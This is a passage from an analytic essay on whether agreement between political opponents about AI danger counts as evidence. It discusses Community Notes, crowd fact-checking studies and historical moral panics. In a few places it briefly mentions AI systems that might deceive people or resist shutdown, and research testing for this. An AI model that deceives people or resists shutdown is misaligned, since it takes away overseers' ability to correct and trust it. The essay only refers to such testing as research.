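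Claveau also let independence vary by degrees and found cases where slightly more independence weakened the evidence. Landes traced those cases to inconsistencies in Claveau's measure of independence and found that they disappeared under a simpler one. The other exceptions remain, so the thesis is not true in general. But political warnings probably resemble the broken gauge more than the randomiser. A campaigner who gives the same speech about AI every week is not making a fresh judgement each time, so the hundredth speech adds no evidence to the first. A warning from a second camp would usually be more informative.

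### Is agreement ever worth anything?

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects arguments from agreement altogether. He concludes that reaching the same result by several different routes has no epistemic advantage.

One of Hudson's targets is multiplying likelihood ratios, which he argues makes support too easy to obtain. He says that a second run of the same experiment is independent of the first, conditional on the claim being true, so a scientist could keep repeating it and drive the claim's probability up to its limit. Using different experiments would then add nothing. But repeating an experiment does not make its results conditionally independent. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, it will probably do so again, and knowing the true temperature does not change that. Hudson acknowledges that repeated procedures may share causes unrelated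 to the truth. Using a different kind of thermometer helps because it is less likely to have the same fault.

Hudson also disputes the biologist Richard Levins's 1966 claim that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins was defending the use of several simplified models of the same population. Each contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions all give the same result, the result probably depends on what the models have in common. Hudson replies with an example of three people in the sixteenth century who wrongly believe, for different reasons, that the sun goes around the earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus unconvincing and the third has read Ptolemy.

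This shows that agreement can mislead, but likelihood ratios allow for that. In the earlier example, the danger was still as likely to be imaginary as real after two fairly reliable and independent camps had warned of it. The three believers are also a poor test. Hudson finds them by asking people why they believe the sun moves, so anyone who disagreed was excluded. All three could also see the sun appear to cross the sky, and this kind of shared, misleading evidence makes a problem difficult in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense.

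The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that when several witnesses agree on details such as a taxi's number, we can be confident in their account even if none of them is especially reliable. A licence plate with six random letters or digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so two people guessing blindly would almost never match. Hudson's best example is a hypothetical driver with a trick plate that displays a false number, which every witness then reports. This possibility limits how confident we can be, but trick plates are rare, so the agreement is still very good evidence.

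The example also suggests that agreement on a specific prediction would be better evidence about AI. Two camps can easily agree by chance that "AI is dangerous", because it is a yes-or-no claim. If they had separately predicted the same specific failure, chance would be a much less plausible explanation, though they could still have drawn on a shared source.

Hudson is right that diversity has no value of its own. Two incompetent camps are not informative just because they differ, and a single reliable source may be better than both. But he grants that even repeating a reliable procedure can make a claim more probable, and that is enough for the likelihood calculation. Using different sources is better than repetition when they are less likely to share a mistake.

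He would prefer to use different sources to learn different things. If one test finds that an object is sweet, another that it is white inside and a third that it is crunchy, we can infer that it is an apple. Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus did more to discredit the earth-centred universe than another poll of astronomers would have. On this view, a union that studies layoffs and a laboratory that tests whether AI systems obey instructions to shut down could together teach us more than two camps that both declare AI dangerous. But their findings would support a single conclusion only if someone showed how they fit together, since layoffs are not evidence that an AI system will disobey instructions to shut down.

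## Experiments on agreement across party lines

Nobody can yet check whether the left and right are correct when they agree that advanced AI is dangerous. People can check the answers to many other questions, and researchers have studied what happens when political opponents judge the same social media posts, news articles and statistics.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), has produced the most data. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar approaches.

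### How the algorithm measures agreement

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm. It predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", by adding four terms:

*predicted rating = general term + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The general term reflects how readily raters overall call notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous the individual rater is. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs through zero. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating, while opposite sides lower it. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

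The algorithm has no data on which party anyone supports. It starts from a table of each rater's rating of each note and searches for the values that best reproduce it. A penalty discourages large values and is five times as heavy on the general, rater and note terms as on the viewpoints. When a shared viewpoint and a good note would explain the same ratings equally well, the algorithm therefore attributes most of the approval to the viewpoint. It then discards raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and repeats the calculation. X shows a note if the note's term reaches 0.40.

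In a small example, the general term is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the algorithm has already placed left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1. Each of two notes has ten raters, eight of whom call it helpful.

- Note A gets "helpful" from eight left-wing raters and "not helpful" from two right-wing ones. The average is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The viewpoint product adds as much on one side as it subtracts on the other, so it cancels out at the midpoint, 0.5. Subtracting the general term leaves a note term of 0.3.
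- Note B gets "helpful" from four of five left-wing raters and four of five right-wing ones. The average is 0.8 on both sides, which leaves a note term of 0.6.

The penalties reduce these figures to about 0.25 and 0.52. X would show note B but not note A, although the same number of people liked each note.

The algorithm discounts the support we would expect from a rater's viewpoint, which is also the reason to take agreement between opponents seriously. But the formula doesn't measure truth. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal of bridging systems like this one as mutual understanding and trust across divides. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm, along with a simpler measure and language models, to help more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint demands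 to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported every statement. Demands are neither true nor false, so a method that finds agreement on them might not find truth when people apply it to facts.

### How accurate are the notes?

In the original evaluation, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. In April 2022, respondents who saw a misleading post with a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. An earlier survey compared the algorithm with simpler ways of choosing notes, such as a supermajority vote. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about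 10 points. Twitter also showed notes to a random set of users as they browsed. These users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts than users who saw no notes.

This is good evidence that the notes persuaded people in both parties, but a well-written false note might have done the same. Someone has to check the notes themselves to find out whether they are accurate.

CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study of a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The team, led by the University of California at San Diego, had an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist among its reviewers. It judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate.

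How much of that accuracy comes from agreement depends on how accurate notes are before anyone rates them. If 80% of proposed notes on vaccines are accurate, a rise to 97% multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by about 8. If 95% are already accurate, the rise multiplies those odds by only 1.7, and most of the accuracy comes from the people who wrote the notes.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favourable results. An automated system checked health notes that had earned the "helpful" label and rejected 14.0% as incorrect and 11.7% as irrelevant. The checker may have made mistakes, and other health topics may be harder than vaccines. The proposed explanation is that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. If so, the bridging algorithm cannot correct the problem, because it removes only the influence of viewpoints on which raters differ, and raters on the left and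 right share this preference for fluent writing.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) provides figures from which we can estimate a likelihood ratio. It covers 29,294 posts on X that users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to fact-check in January and February 2026. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. A displayed note was therefore about 4.4 times as probable on a false post as on a true one, which is useful evidence but well below the threshold of 10 for strong evidence. The absence of a note was almost uninformative, with a ratio of 0.95.

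Grok's verdicts only approximate the truth. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Random errors by Grok would make the measured ratio too low, while it would be too high if Grok sometimes read a note before answering. The 4.4 ratio also reflects the whole process, including whether anyone wrote a note, so the contribution of agreement alone could be larger or smaller.

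### Missing agreement and faked agreement

Most Community Notes on X do not win agreement from both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025, of which 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings or a clearer consensus. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that the share of helpful notes fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that of 43,782 notes X had displayed, 30.2% later disappeared as their status changed.

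X has since increased the supply of notes by letting AI programs write them, starting in September 2025, though human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%, and that a single AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), people and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, but the number of ratings per note fell by 35%.

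The shortage of raters matters most for difficult claims. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 people to rate the claims in about 2,250 vaccine-related posts by how plausible they were and how hard they would be to check. Notes on the harder claims were significantly less likely to become public. Wack and colleagues think that raters avoid the effort, although their data are correlational. If they are right, a lack of agreement on a hard question may only mean that few people made the effort, and any agreement will be mostly about easy questions. The coalition on AI fits this pattern, since its members agree more readily about jobs and children than about loss of control.

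The two sides may also agree because both accept the work of the same third party. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) reports that 8.3% of proposed notes become visible, compared with up to 15.2% of those that link to a fact-checking organisation. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that volunteers are sometimes faster than experts only because professionals have already checked the claim. A reader who has seen the professional verdict learns less from the volunteers' agreement than their number suggests.

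Agreement can also be faked. Using past ratings, Selvam and colleagues found that a few coordinated accounts could pose as people with opposing viewpoints and then support the same note. Among notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten ratings from such accounts. The study examined only the core of the algorithm, without X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this kind of manipulation.

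Truong and colleagues studied the opposite risk by feeding simulated ratings into X's published code. When every rater rated every note and nobody was polarised, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic distribution of ratings, it missed more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. A minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the last one is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of real vaccine notes. But the results suggest that bridging needs many ratings from a wide range of people, whereas the public can judge agreement about AI from only a handful of well-known figures.

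### More agreement, less accuracy

Volunteers on X choose what to rate, but Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) paid Americans to judge a fixed set of 368 news articles in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. In each version of the task, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Some people only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links the searchers had found, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives.

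The researchers then correlated the average liberal rating with the average conservative rating. They also asked how many lay raters it took to predict one journalist's ratings as accurately as other journalists did.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
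| The same, non-political articles | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

The middle rows cover one of the study's two collections of articles. In the other, the correlation between liberals and conservatives rose only from 0.83 to 0.85.

Evidence brought the two sides closer to each other and to the journalists. People agreed most when they reviewed the same links, but large panels matched the journalists best when each person had searched alone, so the extra agreement did not mean greater accuracy. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people into the same mistakes.

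When 18 lay raters did their own searches, their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with a journalist's, compared with 0.65 between one journalist's ratings and another's. A check against professional fact-checkers' ratings gave similar results. The crowd did less well on political articles, where even 54 people did not match three journalists. Liberals' ratings were closer to the journalists' than conservatives' were, but the study does not show whether liberals were more accurate or the journalists shared their leanings. More people dropped out of the search version before it began, so those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

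Earlier studies of crowds reached conflicting conclusions. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, people saw little more than headlines, and Resnick and colleagues calculate that on a like-for-like comparison, a crowd of 50 did slightly worse than one fact-checker. Another team asked people to judge articles within three days of publication. Crowds of 25 were right 62% of the time and a single journalist 69%, a gap that could be due to chance. Crowds may still do worse on fresh news, when no one has published a correction for them to find, and people judging forecasts about superintelligence have no corrections to look up either.

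### Crowds that never met and editors who argue

Opponents sometimes converge without any contact. According to the science magazine Inverse, Becker, Porter and Centola ran two web experiments for *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019). People answered factual questions that tend to divide the parties, saw the estimates of others in their own party, and answered again. Their estimates became more accurate. The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that the two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither had seen the other's. Since neither party could have copied the other, and accuracy rose, the most likely explanation is that both were moving towards the correct answers. People who know the answer tend to revise less than people who are guessing, so a group's average can move towards the truth.

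In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate. That motivation can greatly change people's answers. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans vehemently rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. These extreme groups disappeared when the researchers paid people for accurate estimates, so some of the disagreement between camps is evidently for show. Politicians face different incentives from paid participants, so some of their agreement could also be for show.

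In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether people gain from seeing one another's answers depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how their first estimates are distributed. The same network can therefore improve a crowd's answer to one question and worsen its answer to another. A few prominent people have far more influence on the public debate about AI than anyone else, so results from networks of equals may not apply to it.

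A signature on an open letter gives a yes-or-no verdict, not a probability. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, people of every political leaning were more likely to improve their judgements of news stories when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no verdicts.

Political opponents who edit the same Wikipedia article have to write one text together. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits and found that politically diverse teams produced better articles than teams of moderates or teams from one side. An earlier version, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), explains that a machine-learning model graded each article on a six-step scale from "Stub" to "Featured article", using only its content. The researchers controlled for article length, the number of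 edits and editors, and the editors' average experience. Prominent subjects may still attract more opponents and more careful work, and a thorough, well-organised article can contain errors that the model would not detect.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political polarisation among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength. It describes Shi and colleagues' proposal that polarised teams argue for longer and so produce articles that take more points of view into account. If this is right, agreement between opposing editors is valuable because each side has tried to refute what the other wrote.

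### From fact-checks to forecasts

If someone ran the Community Notes algorithm on warnings about AI, the result would depend on which earlier ratings the algorithm had learned from. If those ratings covered every political subject, its single scale would probably run from left to right, with Sanders and Bannon at opposite ends. Any distrust of technology companies that they share would then count towards the note term, as if it were a sign of quality.

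If the algorithm learned only from ratings of claims about technology companies, it might place both men on the same side. In the earlier example, a note that all ten raters call helpful gets a note term of only about 0.13 if the raters are all at the same end of the scale, compared with 0.25 for note A. This is because, with no raters from the other side, the algorithm attributes most of the approval to a shared viewpoint. So the most informative allies would be people with a record of disagreeing about AI itself.

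The estimated ratio of 4.4 does not apply to warnings of AI catastrophe. It comes from thousands of posts that Grok could check, and from volunteers who had not been recruited to support a particular note. Nobody has a comparable record for such warnings. Campaigns also look for signatories from both sides, much as Konya and colleagues looked for statements that both sides would accept.

We can check some claims about AI now, such as how much water data centres use or how many jobs a company has cut because of automation. If the left and right were usually correct when they agreed on such claims, we would have some reason to trust their agreement about AI more generally, although loss of control is a much harder question than water use.

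## Moral panics that united opponents

Left and right have shared alarms before, and some of those alarms turned out to be false. Sociologists call such an episode a moral panic, a term Stanley Cohen made famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his study of how Britain reacted to clashes between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Grometstein (2010), in *Wrongful Conviction and the Moral Panic About Organized Child Abuse*, explains that activists called claims-makers publicize a problem, blame it on wicked people, whom Cohen called folk devils, and demand that the authorities deal with them. Claims-makers are usually sincere, but they have a stake in being believed. Their claims often go beyond what anyone can check, so people come to treat the claims-makers as the experts.

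In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic:

- concern: people become measurably more worried about some group or behaviour
- hostility: they blame an identifiable set of wrongdoers
- consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious
- disproportion: the worry far exceeds the actual danger
- volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and usually dies down again

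Consensus is one of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic, so we should expect wide agreement in panics as well as in justified alarms, and it does little to distinguish the two. The criteria do not require political opponents to agree, since one camp can panic by itself. But opponents have panicked together, and those episodes show how the four premises of the argument from agreement can fail, though not how often joint alarms are false, because sociologists pick the episodes from alarms they already regard as mistaken.

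### Satanic ritual abuse

During the 1980s, many Americans came to believe that secret groups were torturing children and sacrificing babies. The most famous case began in August 1983, when a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. According to *The Devil in the Shape of a Preschool Teacher* (Shine, 2015), a review of Richard Beck's history of the scare, the police then wrote to the parents of 200 current and former pupils, asking them to question their children. By the end of 1984, social workers had questioned more than 400 children, some of whom described digging up graves and taking part in satanic rites at a cemetery.

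Religious conservatives and feminists both believed such stories, but according to Grometstein, fundamentalist Protestants and conservative Catholics saw satanism in them, while feminists and other secular campaigners saw organised crime, such as a pornography ring. CounterPunch (1999), in a hostile account, named Gloria Steinem and *Ms.* magazine as the most conspicuous feminists in the coalition and argued that the charges had seemed a good way to attack patriarchy and sexual violence. Beck's explanation, as Shine reports it, is that a conservative backlash had made legislators unwilling to listen to most feminist demands, but they would still listen to claims that children were in danger.

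Much of the story came from *Michelle Remembers* (1980), in which the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith described satanic abuse that Smith had supposedly remembered in therapy. Pazder introduced the term "ritual abuse" to American psychiatrists the same year. A physician who had read the book founded a group of abuse specialists that included Kee MacFarlane, a social worker at the agency that interviewed the McMartin children. Pazder and Smith also met the McMartin families. MacFarlane later addressed Congress and helped prosecutors in other cases.

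Police officers heard the story of satanic ritual abuse at training seminars. Lanning's *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992) reported that many of these seminars had the same speakers, who used newspaper cuttings, tabloid television and material from religious organisations as evidence. Officers photocopied the handouts and passed them on, often without knowing who had written them. One training manual, Hurst and Marsh's *Satanic Cult Awareness*, acknowledges that it compiles information from investigators across the country. A pastor, a therapist and a detective could agree about a case because all three had learned the same story.

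Kenneth Lanning was an FBI agent who specialised in crimes against children and had advised on several hundred of these cases. At first he tended to believe the allegations. Believers told him their best evidence was that people all over America who had never met were describing the same events, but Lanning came to see this agreement as the main reason for doubt. People who say aliens abducted them also give similar descriptions without having met. Books, television, support groups and leading questions could all have spread the details of the allegations.

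The number of accounts also made the lack of physical evidence harder to explain. Investigators had dug where witnesses said the bodies were and found none. Suppose each true account of a ritual murder had only a 10% chance of leading the police to physical evidence. If 50 accounts were true, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding nothing would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 100 accounts, it would be about 0.003%.

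Believers had an explanation for why no bodies were found. Pacific Standard's *Conviction of Things Not Seen* reports that in 1985 Pazder told a national television audience that the cults cremated the bodies and used the ashes in their ceremonies. Lanning describes a police specialist who was told that a supposed centre of satanic murder had almost no reported violent crime, and who replied that this was how you could tell it was satanists. But if believers count the absence of bodies as evidence of a cult, just as they would count their discovery, a search for bodies cannot test whether the cult exists.

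The McMartin jury acquitted the defendants on 52 counts and could not agree on the other 13, and a retrial also ended without a conviction. In Jordan, Minnesota, prosecutors charged 24 people, lost the first trial and dropped the charges against everyone else. An official British study by the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine concluded in 1994 that there was no basis for believing that satanic ritual abuse had occurred in Britain.

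Goodman, Qin and colleagues surveyed American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers for *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*. Of the 6,910 who gave usable replies, 2,136 had encountered at least one case of ritual abuse or of abuse connected with religion. Most of these had seen only one or two cases, while 1.4% reported more than a hundred each. A very small group of clinicians accounted for most of the ritual abuse reports. The survey found no hard evidence of the multigenerational cults that patients described, yet the clinicians overwhelmingly believed their patients. In an analysis of cases with and without recovered memories, clinicians' belief in the ritual details was related to how many bizarre features a case had, but not to the evidence for those details.

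The two camps met the first premise only in part, because they agreed about organised abuse but not about Satan. They did not meet the second because both were eager to believe, despite their opposed politics. Conservative Christians already believed in the devil's influence, and feminists had spent years fighting society's denial of child abuse. The third premise failed because both camps got the story from the same books, speakers and specialists. The fourth failed because hypnosis and suggestive interviews could produce the same accounts whether or not anything had happened. Goodman and colleagues interviewed children and found that they knew about the devil but not about satanic sexual abuse. Children were therefore unlikely to have invented the stories alone, which fits Beck's view that they came from adults.

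Individual cases are still disputed. The political scientist Ross Cheit argued in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014) that sceptics had ignored evidence of real crimes. The National Center for Reason and Justice objects in its rebuttal, *The Witch Hunt Narrative*, that Cheit relies on medical findings that doctors have since discredited. Shine finds most of Cheit's case unpersuasive but accepts that a very few of the children probably were abused. Lanning thought that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma. Child abuse is common, which made the story of the cults easier to believe but does not show that the cults existed.

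Some of the most informative doubts about satanic ritual abuse came from people who had reasons to believe in it. Lanning had spent years trying to make the public take child abuse seriously. *The Hard Facts about Satanic Ritual Abuse* (Passantino and Passantino, 1992), published in an evangelical journal, challenged the stories. The evangelical magazine Christianity Today had reported in 1988 that many professionals were coming to believe them, but by 1993 it was promising readers "the truth behind the panic" in *Memories of Satanic Ritual Abuse*. An evangelical who rejects a satanic conspiracy, like the reluctant camp, is going against their own inclinations, so that rejection is better evidence than an atheist's.

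### Comic books

The campaign against comic books after the Second World War united Fredric Wertham, a progressive psychiatrist, with religious conservatives. Wertham had opened a low-cost clinic in Harlem and testified against racial segregation in schools. He believed that comics taught children cruelty and prejudice and helped turn some of them into delinquents. Catholic organisations objected to comics as indecent and a threat to morals, and in the late 1940s pupils at some church schools burned them in public.

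Wertham's book *Seduction of the Innocent* and televised Senate hearings brought the campaign to its height in 1954. Publishers responded by creating the Comics Code, whose rules covered subjects ranging from drug use to respect for authority. CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship, says in *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) that the Code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. Wertham had instead asked for a limit on sales to children. But as Boing Boing (2013) points out, he defined crime comics so broadly that they included *Superman* and stories in which cartoon animals hit each other.

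Wertham relied heavily on case studies of troubled children who read comics. But more than 95% of elementary-school children read them, according to Boing Boing. Even if comics caused delinquency and every delinquent read them, a delinquent would have been at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely to read comics as if comics did not cause delinquency. Without a comparison group, a thousand such cases could not have settled the question, because most delinquents in a clinic would have read comics almost regardless of what caused their delinquency.

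The case studies were also unreliable. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), Carol Tilley, a professor of library science, compared Wertham's book with his private files. She found that Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other possible causes of their behaviour, according to Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. This discredits Wertham's evidence but does not prove that comics were harmless. The Beat's *The Legal View*, a column published after Tilley's study, still maintained that Wertham was right.

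Wertham and the religious campaigners both claimed that comics harmed children. But both were also hostile to cheap commercial entertainment, which gave each a reason to believe the claim. Their sources were partly separate, because Catholic groups were condemning comics before Wertham's book appeared. Those groups could not supply independent clinical evidence that comics caused delinquency, though, and anyone who repeated Wertham's evidence added nothing to it. The fourth premise was the weakest, because neither moral disapproval nor Wertham's method was a good way to find out how comics affected children.

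Expert opinion also changed under pressure. The Child Study Association, which advised parents, at first took a fairly favourable view of comics. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' description of its files, the association was drawn into the hearings and moved towards a more rigid position on "bad comics". A parent who saw it change its position in the 1950s might have taken this as a sign of new evidence, but the change was at least partly an effect of the alarm.

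### Social media and children

Similar worries about children and technology have recurred many times. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle, with novels, radios and smartphones as examples. First, people start to worry about a new technology. Politicians then take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start over instead of building on research about the previous technology. Before they have useful results, another technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

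Social media was the last technology before AI to go through this cycle, and it may not have finished. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who fought to keep state AI laws, sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. Many Democrats disliked the companies' power and their use of children's data, while many Republicans wanted to protect parental authority and keep children away from sexual material. Members of both parties had also heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave Congress and the press the company's internal research on teenagers in 2021.

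Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, psychologists who think social media has damaged a generation, replied that averaging over all screens and both sexes hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. Neither correlation shows whether the technology causes the unhappiness.

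The two parties share a claim about social media, but they also share some sources and a hostility to the companies, so their agreement is weak evidence. They may be right, but researchers still disagree about the danger, so it is hard to say whether the parties can judge it better than chance, as the fourth premise requires.

Left and right may also share a bias against technologies they did not grow up with. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, examine whether people see such technologies as a danger to the young. If they do, people of a similar age could agree that a technology is dangerous whatever their politics. The bias would be especially hard to escape with AI, because no adult grew up with today's chatbots. It is a better explanation for worries about teenagers' chatbot companions than for fear of an AI that nobody can switch off.

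According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and a co-author warn in a later report that research on digital harms, including those of AI, is stuck in a "failing cycle" and moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. Slow research could lead a society to overreact to a harmless technology and fail to act against a harmful one.

### Can we call an alarm a panic while it is going on?

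The main objection to the concept of moral panic is that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without knowing how large the danger is. P. A. J. Waddington made this argument in 1986 against sociologists who had described British fears of mugging as a moral panic but had no standard for how worried people ought to have been. The objection is especially serious in an ongoing dispute, because a person who calls fear of AI a panic assumes that the danger is small without giving a reason to think so.

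Goode and Ben-Yehuda replied that we can sometimes detect disproportion without an exact measure of the danger. They suggested checking whether campaigners exaggerate or invent figures, whether the threat exists at all, whether it gets far more attention than something equally harmful, and whether concern has risen much faster than the problem. In the satanic abuse scare, some campaigners greatly exaggerated the figures. They spoke of 50,000 abducted children a year, while the research that Lanning cites put the number of stereotypical kidnappings at 200 to 300.

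These tests work best when there is something to count, and nobody can count future catastrophes. A low number of past catastrophes is also poor evidence about a technology that does not yet exist. Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the concept of moral panic fits many environmental and technological risks poorly, partly because experts dispute the size of the danger.

Critics also accuse sociologists of applying the label mostly to worries they do not share. Cohen took this criticism seriously in the 2002 edition of his book and suggested that it might sometimes be right to encourage a moral panic, for example about atrocities that the public would prefer to ignore. But the term would then no longer imply that people were more alarmed than they should be.

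A more modest reply is to use the theory only to study how an alarm spreads. Before anyone knows whether the danger is real, an investigator can trace shared sources, look for leading questions and ask what the campaigners gain. Lanning did this when he asked which books the witnesses had read and who had already interviewed them. The answers can lower the likelihood ratio of an agreement if they reveal that the camps shared sources or used poor methods. They can't show that the danger is imaginary, since true warnings also spread through books, conferences and campaigns.

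### The charge against AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called fear of AI a moral panic in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that every important new technology has caused one, and that believers in an AI catastrophe could not say what observation would prove them wrong. He also distinguished sincere campaigners from people who would profit from regulation that kept competitors out. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, has long called alarms about new technology "technopanics" and has applied the idea to AI.

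Other sceptics distrust the industry Andreessen invests in. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) presents the alarm as a campaign by billionaires to profit from public panic. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Ball (2026) adds, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but argues that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

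Andreessen and Tenbarge both reject the extinction story, though they disagree about who is behind it. If agreement between opponents is evidence of danger, theirs should be evidence against it. But each has a motive to reject the story, which weakens that evidence. An investor has a financial reason to dismiss the danger, and a critic of the billionaires has a reason to disbelieve what they say about their own power. Marcus's scepticism has a similar limitation, since someone who wants attention for present harms may resent the attention that extinction receives.

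The historical argument is stronger as a claim about false-alarm rates. If opposed camps often raise the same false alarm about technology, their joint warning about AI is weaker evidence. But a list of famous panics isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, because it leaves out the harmless technologies that never united the two camps and the joint warnings that proved right.

Andreessen's complaint about falsifiability would be serious if people who fear AI reasoned as Pazder did. Someone who treats a disobedient AI system as evidence of danger, and an obedient one as evidence of hidden intentions, makes the same mistake without a separate way to detect deception. But researchers can test whether current systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and a test can come out either way. The results are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, but nobody could test even indirectly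 for a cult that supposedly left no trace.

A person can also exploit a true warning for profit. If AI companies gain from talk of extinction, we should give their statements less weight, but that is no reason to discount evidence collected by someone without that motive. Past errors by people in the industry do not all support the sceptics, because forecasters can underestimate a technology as well as overestimate it.

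### The autumn of 2026

The alarm intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, posted a warning that spread widely on X. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not said what people should do about it. Coxon then told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. The table applies Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria to the months that followed, using evidence available in early December.

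| Criterion | Evidence | Can we judge it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | In late September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast; 63% had told Pew much the same in February | Yes. Concern is high, but this measure had hardly risen |
| Hostility | Sanders and Bannon both blame technology billionaires | Yes, for blame of the companies |
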